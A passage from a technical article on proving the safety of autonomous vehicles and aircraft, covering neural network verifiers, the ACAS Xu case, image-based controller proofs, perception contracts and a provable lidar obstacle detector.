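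The method can also carry some evidence across an update. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) studied this case in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One*. In a simple version, an assessor who is 95% sure that the old release met the goal, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, can be at least 85% sure that the new one meets it. Regaining 95% confidence that the new release is better than human then takes about 123 million miles without a death, or about seven months at Waymo's pace. That is less than half the mileage the 3/p rule requires, but many releases are in service for less than seven months. The assessor's 90% confidence must also come from evidence about the change itself, such as simulations, tests of the altered component, or a proof that retraining preserved some property of the network.

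## Formal proofs about the network itself

Once training ends, a network's weights are fixed, so its output for any input can be calculated. A verifier is a program that does this calculation for a set of inputs at once and checks whether any of them could produce a forbidden output. Verification requires no test driving, and engineers can repeat it on the new weights after a software update. The value of the proof depends on whether the set of inputs resembles what a sensor would deliver. For large networks, the calculation may never finish.

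### How a verifier bounds the output

Most verifiers handle networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Without such units, a network would reduce to one linear formula, and finding its largest value would be easy. Each ReLU adds a bend to the formula that the verifier has to account for.

Two neurons are enough to show the main techniques. Let a network have one input x and compute

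h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose y is a steering correction in degrees, x can be any value between −1 and 2, and the specification requires that y never exceed 1.2.

The technique that needs the least computation propagates intervals through the layers. If x is between −1 and 2, then h₁ is between 0 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so the output y must lie between −1 and 2. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the specification, because it combines values of h₁ and h₂ that cannot occur together. h₁ reaches 2 only when x is 2, while h₂ is 0 only when x is at most 1.

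A method called CROWN uses straight lines instead of intervals. The graph of h₁ is flat and then rises, so it lies below the line joining its two ends, which is 2(x + 1)/3. The graph of h₂ lies above any line that passes through its bend with a slope between 0 and 1, such as 2(x − 1)/3. Together these lines give

y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − 2(x − 1)/3 = 4/3.

The x terms cancel because both lines refer to the same input, a connection that the intervals lost. The upper bound has fallen from 2 to 1.33, but it is still above 1.2. The choice of slope matters, since a slope of 0 under h₂ gives 2 again. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore searches for good slopes automatically, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

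The verifier can remove the remaining slack by splitting the input range at 0.5. For x between −1 and 0.5, the second neuron is 0, so y equals h₁ and is at most 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 2, the first neuron equals x and the line x − 1 bounds the second from below, so y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1, and the specification holds for every input in the range.

The computation needed for splitting grows quickly. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 pieces, but halving the range of each pixel in a 128-pixel image produces about 3 × 10³⁸. A verifier can instead split on the neurons, treating each ReLU as either active or inactive, but 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Practical tools rely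 on most combinations being impossible or irrelevant. When they run out of time, their bounds are still valid but may be wider than the true range, so a failure to prove safety does not show that the network is unsafe.

### ACAS Xu, the favourable case

The developers of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, first stored its advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That was a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude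 determine which network runs.

Because the inputs are already physical quantities, "the intruder is close and directly ahead" can be written as a few inequalities. Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications of this kind. Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It lets a ReLU's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, fixes the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two linear cases only after repeated fixes have failed. After splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs, it could often eliminate all the others.

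Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified encounters with an intruder directly ahead. For a distant and much slower intruder, it proved a limit on the score of "clear of conflict" in 41 networks and ran out of time on four, after more than four days of computing. It also found a case where a network disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to fix the disagreement by retraining.

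One of the failures came from a fault in the specification. The team had required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, and 35 networks violated this. The team judged this behaviour acceptable on inspection, because the networks were built to favour repeating the previous advisory. Even with just five physical inputs, the engineers' first specification did not match what they wanted.

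The calculations have since become routine. The 2026 competition included all 186 combinations of network and specification and allowed up to 116 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled every one, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

### Safe advisories and unsafe encounters

Each of the ten specifications concerns a single run of a network, and none mentions a collision. In flight, an aircraft receives a new advisory every second, and its turn in response changes the network's next inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the networks prevent collisions over whole encounters. They made the task as easy as they reasonably could by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

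Their method works backwards from the collision. They divided all situations with the aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and with no vertical separation, into about 1.27 million small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks to check whether they would have issued the advisory that leads to that set. They repeated this step, going further back in time. If a chain of steps reaches back to when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, an ordinary encounter can end in a collision.

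The search usually found such a chain within a minute. It rounds positions, speeds and angles to a grid to keep the number of cases finite. Bak and Tran therefore replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still came within 500 feet. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back toward that path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

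Random testing would probably have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft were also converging in altitude, and found an average of 0.07 failures per batch. A single batch, which is as many encounters as the developers had originally simulated, would have had about a 93% chance of showing none. The fastest aircraft to fail in all 150 million simulations was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 964. (The simulations sampled every speed and angle equally, so the rates do not predict how often real aircraft would collide.)

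A proof did succeed for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only if input rounding is built into the system and collisions are checked once a second. The network replaced a large lookup table, and it behaves like one when its inputs are rounded.

The Reluplex proofs remain correct, but this finding shows that a network can satisfy several sensible requirements on single decisions and still fail at the task, even when its perception is perfect. Verifying a car's whole behaviour is at least this hard, and the verification must also cover the camera.

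### Small changes to pixels

For cameras, verifiers mostly prove local robustness over the set of images that differ from one photograph by at most ε at each pixel. This set describes slight sensor noise and some deliberate attacks well.

The ε-neighbourhood describes fog and darkness poorly. Fog changes nearly every pixel by a large amount and in a coordinated way, with distant parts of the scene changing most. At night, headlights brighten some parts of the road while everything else darkens. If ε is large enough for the neighbourhood of a daytime photograph to include the same scene at night, the neighbourhood also includes images in which neighbouring pixels turn black and white at random. A camera would not produce these images, and no useful network could be expected to respond correctly to all of them.

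Verifiers can handle only far smaller values of ε. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to be verifiable on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ε at 2 steps on a brightness scale of 255, a barely visible change, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.0% would stay correct under every permitted change. At 8 steps, the figures for a comparable network were 57.2% and 35.5%. Training a network so that larger neighbourhoods can be verified also makes it less accurate.

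Specifications that describe a physical change directly can still be limited to very small changes. One benchmark in the competition concerns a camera that moves through a room. Its specifications cover movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre, because even a small movement changes many pixels in complicated ways.

### A generated camera on a runway

Researchers at Stanford approached the problem by making the images smaller and then generating them. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a network to keep a taxiing Cessna on course in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They cropped each image from a wing-mounted camera, divided it into 128 boxes and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each box. This produced an 8 × 16 greyscale image in which the painted lines were still visible. A network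 with only 32 ReLUs estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula turned these estimates into a rudder command.

In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never much more than a metre off the centreline after 20 seconds. Julian and colleagues then used a verifier to find the worst small disturbance to each image, and a search algorithm to combine these disturbances into sequences. They could steer the aircraft off the taxiway by changing each pixel by no more than 2.8% of the brightness range. At one disturbance level, always pushing the aircraft in the same direction was not enough, and the search found that it had to swing right and then sharply left. The failures depended on the aircraft crossing the centreline in a gap between its painted dashes. Checking the network's robustness around individual images would not have shown how much disturbance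 the aircraft could tolerate, because errors accumulate from one image to the next.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) made it possible to prove this system safe. They trained a second network, a generator, on 10,000 simulated images to draw the view from any position and heading. Two further inputs accounted for other variation, such as whether a dash was visible. They then joined the generator to the controller to form a single network that took these four inputs and produced a steering command. Because the 128 pixels were now internal to the network, "the aircraft is 3 metres left of the centreline" could be written as an inequality on its inputs, as in ACAS Xu.

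The proof divides the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounds the steering command in each, and calculates which cells the aircraft could reach next. It shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. If the aircraft starts within 10 degrees of the right heading, it settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

This proof covers a closed loop that includes images, but only images that the generator can produce. The generator has four inputs, so its images form a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. Almost every real image lies at least slightly off that surface, so the proof does not strictly apply to it. To extend the guarantee to a real camera, engineers would have to prove that the aircraft stays safe for every image within some distance of the surface, and then show by testing that real images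 fall within that distance.

Katz and colleagues began this testing by measuring how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. The worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But the training images all showed one 200-metre stretch of one runway and also came from the X-Plane simulator, so the measurement compares the generator with a simulator rather than with real images. Even if 99.9% of real images were close enough, and misses were independent, an aircraft that took 40 images while covering those 200 metres would have a 4% chance of meeting at least one image outside the proof. Such an image need not cause an accident, but the proof wouldn't rule one out.

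Later work has made the calculation more precise without changing what it covers. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) analysed two control steps together instead of rounding outwards to whole cells after each one. This shrank the region in which the taxiing aircraft finally settles from 661 cells to 240. The paper also verified an emergency braking system that uses convolutional layers, which are standard for images. Analysing three steps together proved 2,669 of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed safe, while simulations showed that 3,463 were unsafe and the rest remained undecided. Reducing the controller's rate from 20 decisions a second to 5 made its braking slightly worse but verification easier, leaving only 3.5% undecided, since each step then carries the car further and rounding matters less. Cai and colleagues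 state that safety with a generated camera does not guarantee safety in the real world.

The taxiing network has a designed interface, since it reports a position and a heading. An engineer could assume a limit on the error in those two numbers, as in a perception contract, and leave the images out of the proof. This isn't possible with a network that maps pixels straight to steering, because it doesn't report either number.

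### Steering through fog, night and low sun

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, September 2026) attempts a proof for that kind of network. The researchers trained four end-to-end steering networks in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Two drove on a highway and two on an urban arterial road with tighter corners. On each road, one network learned only from clear conditions, and the other also learned from fog, night and low sun. The networks are small, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs, and each learned by imitating a larger network that resembles PilotNet. The car travelled at a constant 20 miles per hour, and the networks controlled only the steering.

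To describe the disturbances, the team rendered the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. They then considered every blend of the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The image is clear at s = 0 and shows the full fog at s = 1, so the verifier has one unknown number per view instead of thousands of unknown pixels. The team first tried a standard mathematical model of fog, which reproduced the look of CARLA's fog fairly well. They abandoned it because the network's steering changed far more with the model's images than with the rendered ones, which suggests that a disturbance model can look realistic to people and still be wrong for the network.

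The specification comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, to spare on each side. If a steering error Δδ persists for T seconds at speed v in a car with wheelbase L, the car drifts sideways by approximately

v²T²Δδ / 2L.

Setting this equal to 0.668 metres, with T at 1.85 seconds, gives the largest error the car can tolerate, about 0.84 degrees at the wheels. This tolerance applies to an error that persists, so the team compared it with the average steering deviation over views spaced along the whole route. Each view could have its own value of s. The arterial road had 133 views, so testing ten strengths at each would take 10¹³³ combinations. The verifier covered all of them in a few minutes on one graphics processor by using CROWN and splitting the range of s at each view into 16 pieces.

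The team also tested every network on three drives in each condition. The distances in the table are the furthest the car strayed from the lane centre, and "certified" means that the bound stayed within the tolerance.

| Network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained (5,152 ReLUs) | Stayed in lane, 0.91 ft | Stayed in lane, 1.32 ft; certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
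| Highway, mixed-trained (15,456) | Stayed in lane, 0.39 ft | Stayed in lane, 0.37 ft; certified | Stayed in lane, 0.85 ft; certified | Stayed in lane, 0.54 ft; certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained (50,944) | Stayed in lane, 1.37 ft | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified | Left lane; not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained (101,888) | Stayed in lane, 1.30 ft | Stayed in lane, 1.95 ft; not certified | Stayed in lane, 1.00 ft; not certified | Stayed in lane, 2.19 ft; certified |

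The clear column has no verdicts because the verifier measures deviation from the clear image, which is zero there by definition. The verifier and the drives agree in ten of the other twelve cases, and no certified network left its lane. They disagree on the arterial network in fog and at night, where the verifier refused to certify a network that stayed in its lane. A loose bound did not cause these refusals, because Ghalan and colleagues found specific patterns of fog and darkness along the road that push the average about 20% past the tolerance. The strength in these patterns changes about every 14 metres, which is conceivable for patches of fog but not for night.

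The arterial network trained only on clear conditions had its largest deviations at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. At full strength, its average deviation was 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so an engineer who ran the verifier only on the fully rendered conditions would have approved both. But the deviation reached 1.01 times the tolerance in fog at a strength of 0.41, and 1.87 times the tolerance in low sun at a strength of 0.60. Checking the two ends of a range is common practice in testing, and it would have missed the worst case in both conditions.

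Ghalan and colleagues use these intermediate peaks to explain why the car left its lane on every lap. That seems doubtful, because the car drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated deviation was within the tolerance. Although the verdict was right, the criterion was wrong about the conditions the team drove, and nobody has yet driven the intermediate ones. The excess in fog is also so small that shortening T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would remove it.

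T is the weakest number in the calculation. The team fitted it to the steering bias at which cars actually began to leave the lane on the highway, so the six agreements there are partly a result of the fitting, although the highway verdicts stay the same across a fairly wide range of T values. The arterial road is a fairer test because the team kept T unchanged, and the agreement there was four out of six.

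The averaging is a more basic problem. A car that steers a degree too far right for half the route and a degree too far left for the other half has an average deviation of zero and still leaves the road. The team tried using the worst single view instead, but that rejected networks that drove well. The verifier therefore proves a bound on an average, but inferring from it that the car "stays in its lane" relies on a rule of thumb that worked in most of the cases tried.

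The criterion also treats the whole 2.19-foot margin as available for the disturbance, but the mixed-trained arterial network already strayed by 1.30 feet in clear conditions. A tolerance based on the remaining 0.89 feet would be less than half as large. The criterion doesn't subtract this existing error, which may be why the network was certified in low sun but used up its entire margin when it drove.

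The images also come from fixed positions along the route. Once a car drifts, its camera records views that the verification didn't cover, and whether the car recovers depends on those views. The taxiing proofs are better in this respect because they cover every position the aircraft can reach.

Blending two images also doesn't accurately reproduce the conditions between them. The blend moves every pixel by the same fraction, but in real fog of half the density, the far end of the road fades by a larger fraction of its full-fog amount than the near end does. Similarly, an even mixture of a noon image and a midnight image doesn't look like dusk. The team left out rain because CARLA draws it with random elements that two fixed images can't represent.

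Still, the study shows that a proof about emergent perception is possible when the task can be specified without naming any object. Lane keeping is such a task because the specification can limit steering deviation instead of describing the lane. The task involved no traffic or pedestrians stepping into the road, and the blend contains no variable for a pedestrian's position.

### How large a network a verifier can handle

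In the July 2026 competition, 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect answers from it.

Eight of the other tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and most came from a tool with a last-minute bug that corrupted its output. But the organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so some false proofs may have gone unnoticed. Verifiers also calculate with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that Reluplex did not fully guard against rounding errors. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program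 can check. A safety case that relies on a verifier would need similar proofs.

The networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, and some of its specifications allow only one pixel to change. Other large entries have only two or five inputs. One benchmark covers vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as current language models and here take whole images as input. Its two networks have at most 76,000 parameters because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

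Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as VGG16 and about 450,000 times as many as the larger of those two transformers. It also takes input from several cameras at once. The steering networks in the CARLA study are closer to PilotNet. Verification of end-to-end driving has therefore roughly reached the size of the networks used for driving in 2016, and only for one-dimensional disturbances.

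A network's parameter count only roughly predicts how hard it is to verify. The competition includes pairs of networks that compute the same function, where one is much harder to verify because its neurons switch between active and inactive more often. In the CARLA study, adding layers made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times looser than widening the existing layers did. Developers can therefore choose a network's shape and training to make it easier to verify, and verifiers may benefit from knowing what its parts do. Neither approach is likely to close a gap of several hundred thousand soon, although tools are improving quickly.

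For networks that exact methods cannot handle, two of the competing tools, NNV and n2v, offer a mode based on conformal prediction. It runs the network on a sample of inputs and derives a range that should contain the output with a stated probability. This mode scales to much larger networks, but its bound is statistical and holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the sample.

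## Proofs that assume a limit on perception error

No verifier can yet handle a driving network with billions of parameters, but a perception contract lets engineers leave the network out of the proof. They prove that the rest of the system is safe as long as perception errors stay within the contract's limit, and separately gather evidence that the errors do stay within it. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, which software engineers have long used for programs too large to verify whole. Each component comes with assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and two components can be combined if the guarantees of one satisfy the assumptions of the other. The usual split for a vision-based vehicle puts the camera and its networks in one component and the controller in the other (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of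 Vision-Based Autonomy*). This split requires a designed interface between the two.

### The RSS following distance

The RSS rules for safe distances (short for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety) show what the controller's half of such a proof looks like. They specify how far a car must stay behind the one in front to be able to stop in time, whatever the front car does. In the worst case, the front car, travelling at speed v_f, brakes as hard as it can, at b_front. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes a time ρ to respond and may even be accelerating at a during that time. It then brakes at b_rear, the weakest braking that the rules allow it. The gap must be at least

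d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_rear) − v_f² / (2 b_front).

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. Then d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 metres.

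Perception supplies both the front car's speed and the actual gap, which the controller compares with d. If perception estimates the speed at 22 metres per second instead of 20, the last term grows from 25 to 30.25 metres, and the computed distance falls by 5.25 metres to 35.1. In the worst case, a car following at that distance hits the stationary front car at about 6.5 metres per second. Underestimating the speed only makes the car keep a longer distance than it needs.

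An engineer who knows the limits of these errors can build them into the rule. If the reported speed is off by at most 2 metres per second and the reported gap by at most 1 metre, the controller can subtract 2 from every reported speed and 1 from every reported gap. At a reported 20 metres per second, it then has to keep a reported gap of 46.1 metres. The proof holds again, but the car has to follow nearly 6 metres further back.

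As with the pedestrian at the kerb, no margin helps if perception misses the front car altogether. The assumption must therefore also state which vehicles perception always reports, and from what distance.

### Conformance and correctness

A perception contract states such assumptions in general form. Let x be the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, and let h(x, e) be the report that perception produces in that state under conditions e, such as light and fog. The controller g turns a report into an action, and the physics f turns a state and an action into the next state. Let R be a set of safe states. A contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted reports, and it must satisfy two conditions:

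- Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x), for every x in R and every e in the stated range of conditions.
- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R, for every x in R and every report y in M(x).

Conformance means real perception makes only the permitted errors. Correctness means the controller keeps the vehicle safe under any permitted errors, even in the worst possible order. Engineers can prove correctness, because it involves only the controller and the physics, but they can only test conformance, because nobody can write down h as a formula. Permitting larger errors makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

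Researchers at the University of Illinois first used such contracts for lane keeping on a straight road. They divided the possible states into regions and fitted a simple linear formula for the permitted reports in each (recounted in Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*). They then used program analysis to prove that the car stays in its lane if the reports conform, and checked conformance against recorded data.

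*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft begins its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, at a height of 120 metres. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or abandon the landing. The team varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

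Their algorithm looks for lighting conditions in which the landing is provably safe. It samples combinations of position and lighting, compares the reported positions with the true ones, and fits a contract to the errors. It then calculates everywhere the aircraft could go with any errors the contract allows. If any of those places are outside the boxes, the algorithm removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, divides the starting positions into smaller groups, and fits a new contract.

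After 12 rounds, every reachable position was inside the boxes. Engineers would have struggled to guess which conditions would be accepted. When the sun was 14 to 23 degrees from the runway's direction, perception worked well in dim ambient light, because the sun made up for the dimness, but failed in near-normal light, because glare hid the runway's features. All 30 test landings in the accepted conditions stayed inside the boxes, while eight of ten in the rejected conditions did not.

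The proof assumes that every report conforms to the contract, but only 92.4% of the sampled reports did. In the 30 test landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 reports conformed, which leaves an average of 14 per landing that did not. The proof therefore may not strictly have applied to many of the landings that went well, and in one of them the aircraft left the region calculated in the proof. A single bad report probably does little harm because the aircraft barely moves before the next one arrives. The proof doesn't take this into account, so it doesn't establish how many bad reports in a row would be too many.

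Li and colleagues achieved a conformance rate of only 72.4% for a racing drone that flew through gates in a simulated laboratory. Even so, all 20 test flights in the accepted conditions stayed on course, while 19 of the 20 in other conditions went off course.

The conformance rates are statistical estimates. With about 34,000 samples, a standard inequality guarantees, at 99.9% confidence, that the true rate is at most one percentage point below the measured one. This guarantee assumes that the contract was fixed before sampling, but Li and colleagues fitted theirs to the same samples, so the figure is slightly optimistic. A bigger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the rate holds only if the aircraft meets the sampled conditions as often in service as in the sample.

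### Correcting reports at runtime

A contract gives the permitted reports for each true state, but a car on the road has only the report. Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract by computing, for each report, the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then treats the most dangerous of these states as the true one. If the camera reports a gap of 30 metres and the true gap could be anywhere from 24 to 33 metres, the controller uses 24 metres.

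They prove that this keeps the car safe if perception conforms to the contract, so that the true state is always in the set, and if any action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the less risky ones. The second condition is natural for braking, since a car that brakes in time for a vehicle 24 metres ahead will also stop for one at 33. It is less obvious for steering, because a sharp left turn that saves a car at the right edge of its lane may be wrong for a car already left of centre. The team combined distance, lane position and heading into one measure of risk and chose the weights by trial, so this condition has weaker support than the theorem might suggest.

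The tests used the CARLA driving simulator. A car had to keep its lane and follow another vehicle on three stretches of road, in six kinds of weather, with three steering controllers, for 54 scenarios in all. When the simulator supplied the true positions, the car was safe in all 54. When two standard networks supplied them, one for vehicles and one for lanes, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. In the other 45 it left its lane or hit the vehicle in front.

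The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe, and the nine that were already safe stayed safe. Journeys took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car did not become safe by driving very slowly. In the logs of the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true state had fallen outside the computed set, so the contract did not hold. A network trained on about 5,000 examples computed these sets, which contained the true state in 91.2% of test cases.

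One steering controller accounted for nine of the 12 losses, another for three and the third for none, although all three drove the same roads in the same weather. Some controllers therefore seem to tolerate a broken contract much better than others. The theorem can't be used to predict which ones, because it applies only when the contract holds.

Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested a similar method on a real quadcopter. It had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. For each estimate of the pad's position, a small network computed an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. If the ellipsoid was too big for the box, the quadcopter flew closer and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, whereas a version that relied on its first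 estimate failed in nine of ten.

The true position fell outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. Most of the perception error came from a lag between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter, and the network's training data had one particular lag. When the team increased the lag by enlarging the camera's image buffer from one to five, that share rose to 11.05%. The pad, room and vision software had not changed, so a contract can fail because of a software setting that few engineers would consider part of the environment.

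### Confidence that the assumption still holds

A contract is either satisfied or not, so it works poorly for perception that satisfies it 92% of the time. Peper and colleagues replace the fixed limit with probabilities. They divide the possible states into small tiles and count how often perception makes errors of each size in each tile. Because the data are limited, they turn each frequency into an interval, such as 5% to 12%. A model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of different outcomes, then finds the lowest chance of success consistent with those intervals.

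That chance applies to the environment where the team collected the data. For a new environment, they collect fresh data and calculate the probability that its error frequencies lie within the old intervals. They can then say, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system is safe there with probability at least 1 − β. Here 1 − γ is the confidence that the model of perception fits the new environment, and 1 − β is the minimum probability that a given run is safe if the model fits. If a model guarantees 99.9% safety but has only a 70% chance of fitting, the overall guarantee is about 70%, because the model guarantees nothing in the cases where it doesn't fit.

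Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new frequencies, but they also include worse ones. This lowers the guaranteed chance of success, which the model checker calculates for the worst frequencies in the intervals.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on two simple simulated problems, an agent moving towards a waypoint and a car climbing out of a valley. In one test with the agent, the method guaranteed a 58% chance of success, although the agent succeeded every time. The guarantee also depended heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, halving the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5 raised it from 3.6% to 99.98%.

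The reported confidence that the model fitted was between 65% and 78% when the environment was unchanged. It dropped to zero when the team biased the sensor enough to cut the success rate to about half or less. The method therefore detects large changes, but the team left out smaller ones because it could not say for certain whether they fell outside the model.

The reported confidence is the median over all tiles, which the team preferred because tiles with little data made the worst-case figure unstable. But the theorem holds only if the model fits every tile. If the model had an independent 75% chance of fitting each of 100 tiles, the chance that it fit all of them would be about 3 in 10 trillion. The median can help detect changed conditions, but it is far too high to serve as the outer probability in the guarantee.

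### An obstacle detector with a derived limit

All these contracts depend on measured error rates because neural networks or other complex vision software produce the reports. When perception is simple enough, engineers can derive the limit on error instead. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is probably the strongest case for hand-written perception. It analyses Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that finds obstacles in lidar data by geometry alone, and derives which obstacles the algorithm always detects.

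A spinning lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a fixed angle. For each direction, the algorithm calculates the slope of the line from each return to the next, starting with the lowest beam. The slope is 0 degrees along a flat road and 90 degrees up the back of a lorry. The algorithm marks an obstacle wherever the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

Suppose the lidar is 2 metres above the road, three neighbouring beams point 3.0, 2.7 and 2.4 degrees downwards, and an obstacle 20 centimetres high stands 40 metres away. The lowest beam hits the road at 38.2 metres. At 40 metres, the other two are 11 and 32 centimetres above the road, so only the middle beam hits the obstacle. The line between the points where the lowest and middle beams land slopes at 3.5 degrees, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm treats the obstacle as road.

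If the obstacle is at least 32 centimetres high, two beams hit it, and the line between those two points is vertical. The slope then goes from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more, and the algorithm must mark an obstacle. For this lidar, the minimum height it always detects at 40 metres is therefore 32 centimetres. Bansal and colleagues prove the general version for any distance and set of beams. For the lidar in Waymo's public dataset, the minimum height was below half a metre everywhere within its 75-metre range.

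The theorem assumes that every beam that hits something solid returns a signal, which rules out fog, rain, dust and smoke, as well as surfaces that are transparent or unusually absorbent or reflective. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means at least 17 centimetres at 75 metres. At least one beam must also reach the road in front of the obstacle, so a lidar on the roof can't cover the first few metres around the car. The basic theorem also assumes a flat road, a vertical obstacle and exact measurements, but further results extend it to slopes, raised obstacles and small measurement errors. An obstacle whose face slopes at less than 10 degrees can still escape detection.

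People can understand and check these assumptions, which is an advantage over a measured conformance rate. For example, an engineer can look up whether it is foggy, but not whether today's images resemble a training set.

Bansal and colleagues also ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The team inspected these by eye and attributed 153 to labels that were too large or out of place, and ten to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into pieces, so they counted no actual misses. The explanations are plausible, but the researchers were judging the failures of a detector they were promoting. Many of the obstacles are also the same objects in successive frames, so they are not independent encounters.

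The analysis leaves out the type of object. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car doesn't need it to avoid a collision, because a car that stays out of the combined area of all obstacles hits none of them. This is correct if the obstacles' positions are known at every moment. But the car has to predict where moving obstacles will be, and the right prediction for a child at the kerb differs from the one for a lamp post.

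The theorem also doesn't cover false alarms. It applies only to the step that separates obstacles from road. Later steps in the algorithm remove noise and group points into objects, largely to reduce false alarms, and nobody has proved that they never remove a real obstacle.

### A lidar checker for learned driving software

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this detector, Depth Clustering, to guard a conventional driving system built on neural networks. The design follows the Simplex architecture from control engineering, in which a simple, well-understood controller takes over when a complex one is about to cause harm. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, is the complex part and normally drives the car. A safety layer runs Depth Clustering and compares the obstacles it finds with Apollo's list of objects. If an obstacle is missing from the list and the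 car could hit it, the layer applies the brakes.

This supports a guarantee about the whole car for stationary obstacles above a stated height. If the detector always finds such an obstacle in time to leave a stopping distance D, the car can brake at a, and the delay is at most L, the car avoids the obstacle as long as its speed is below

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

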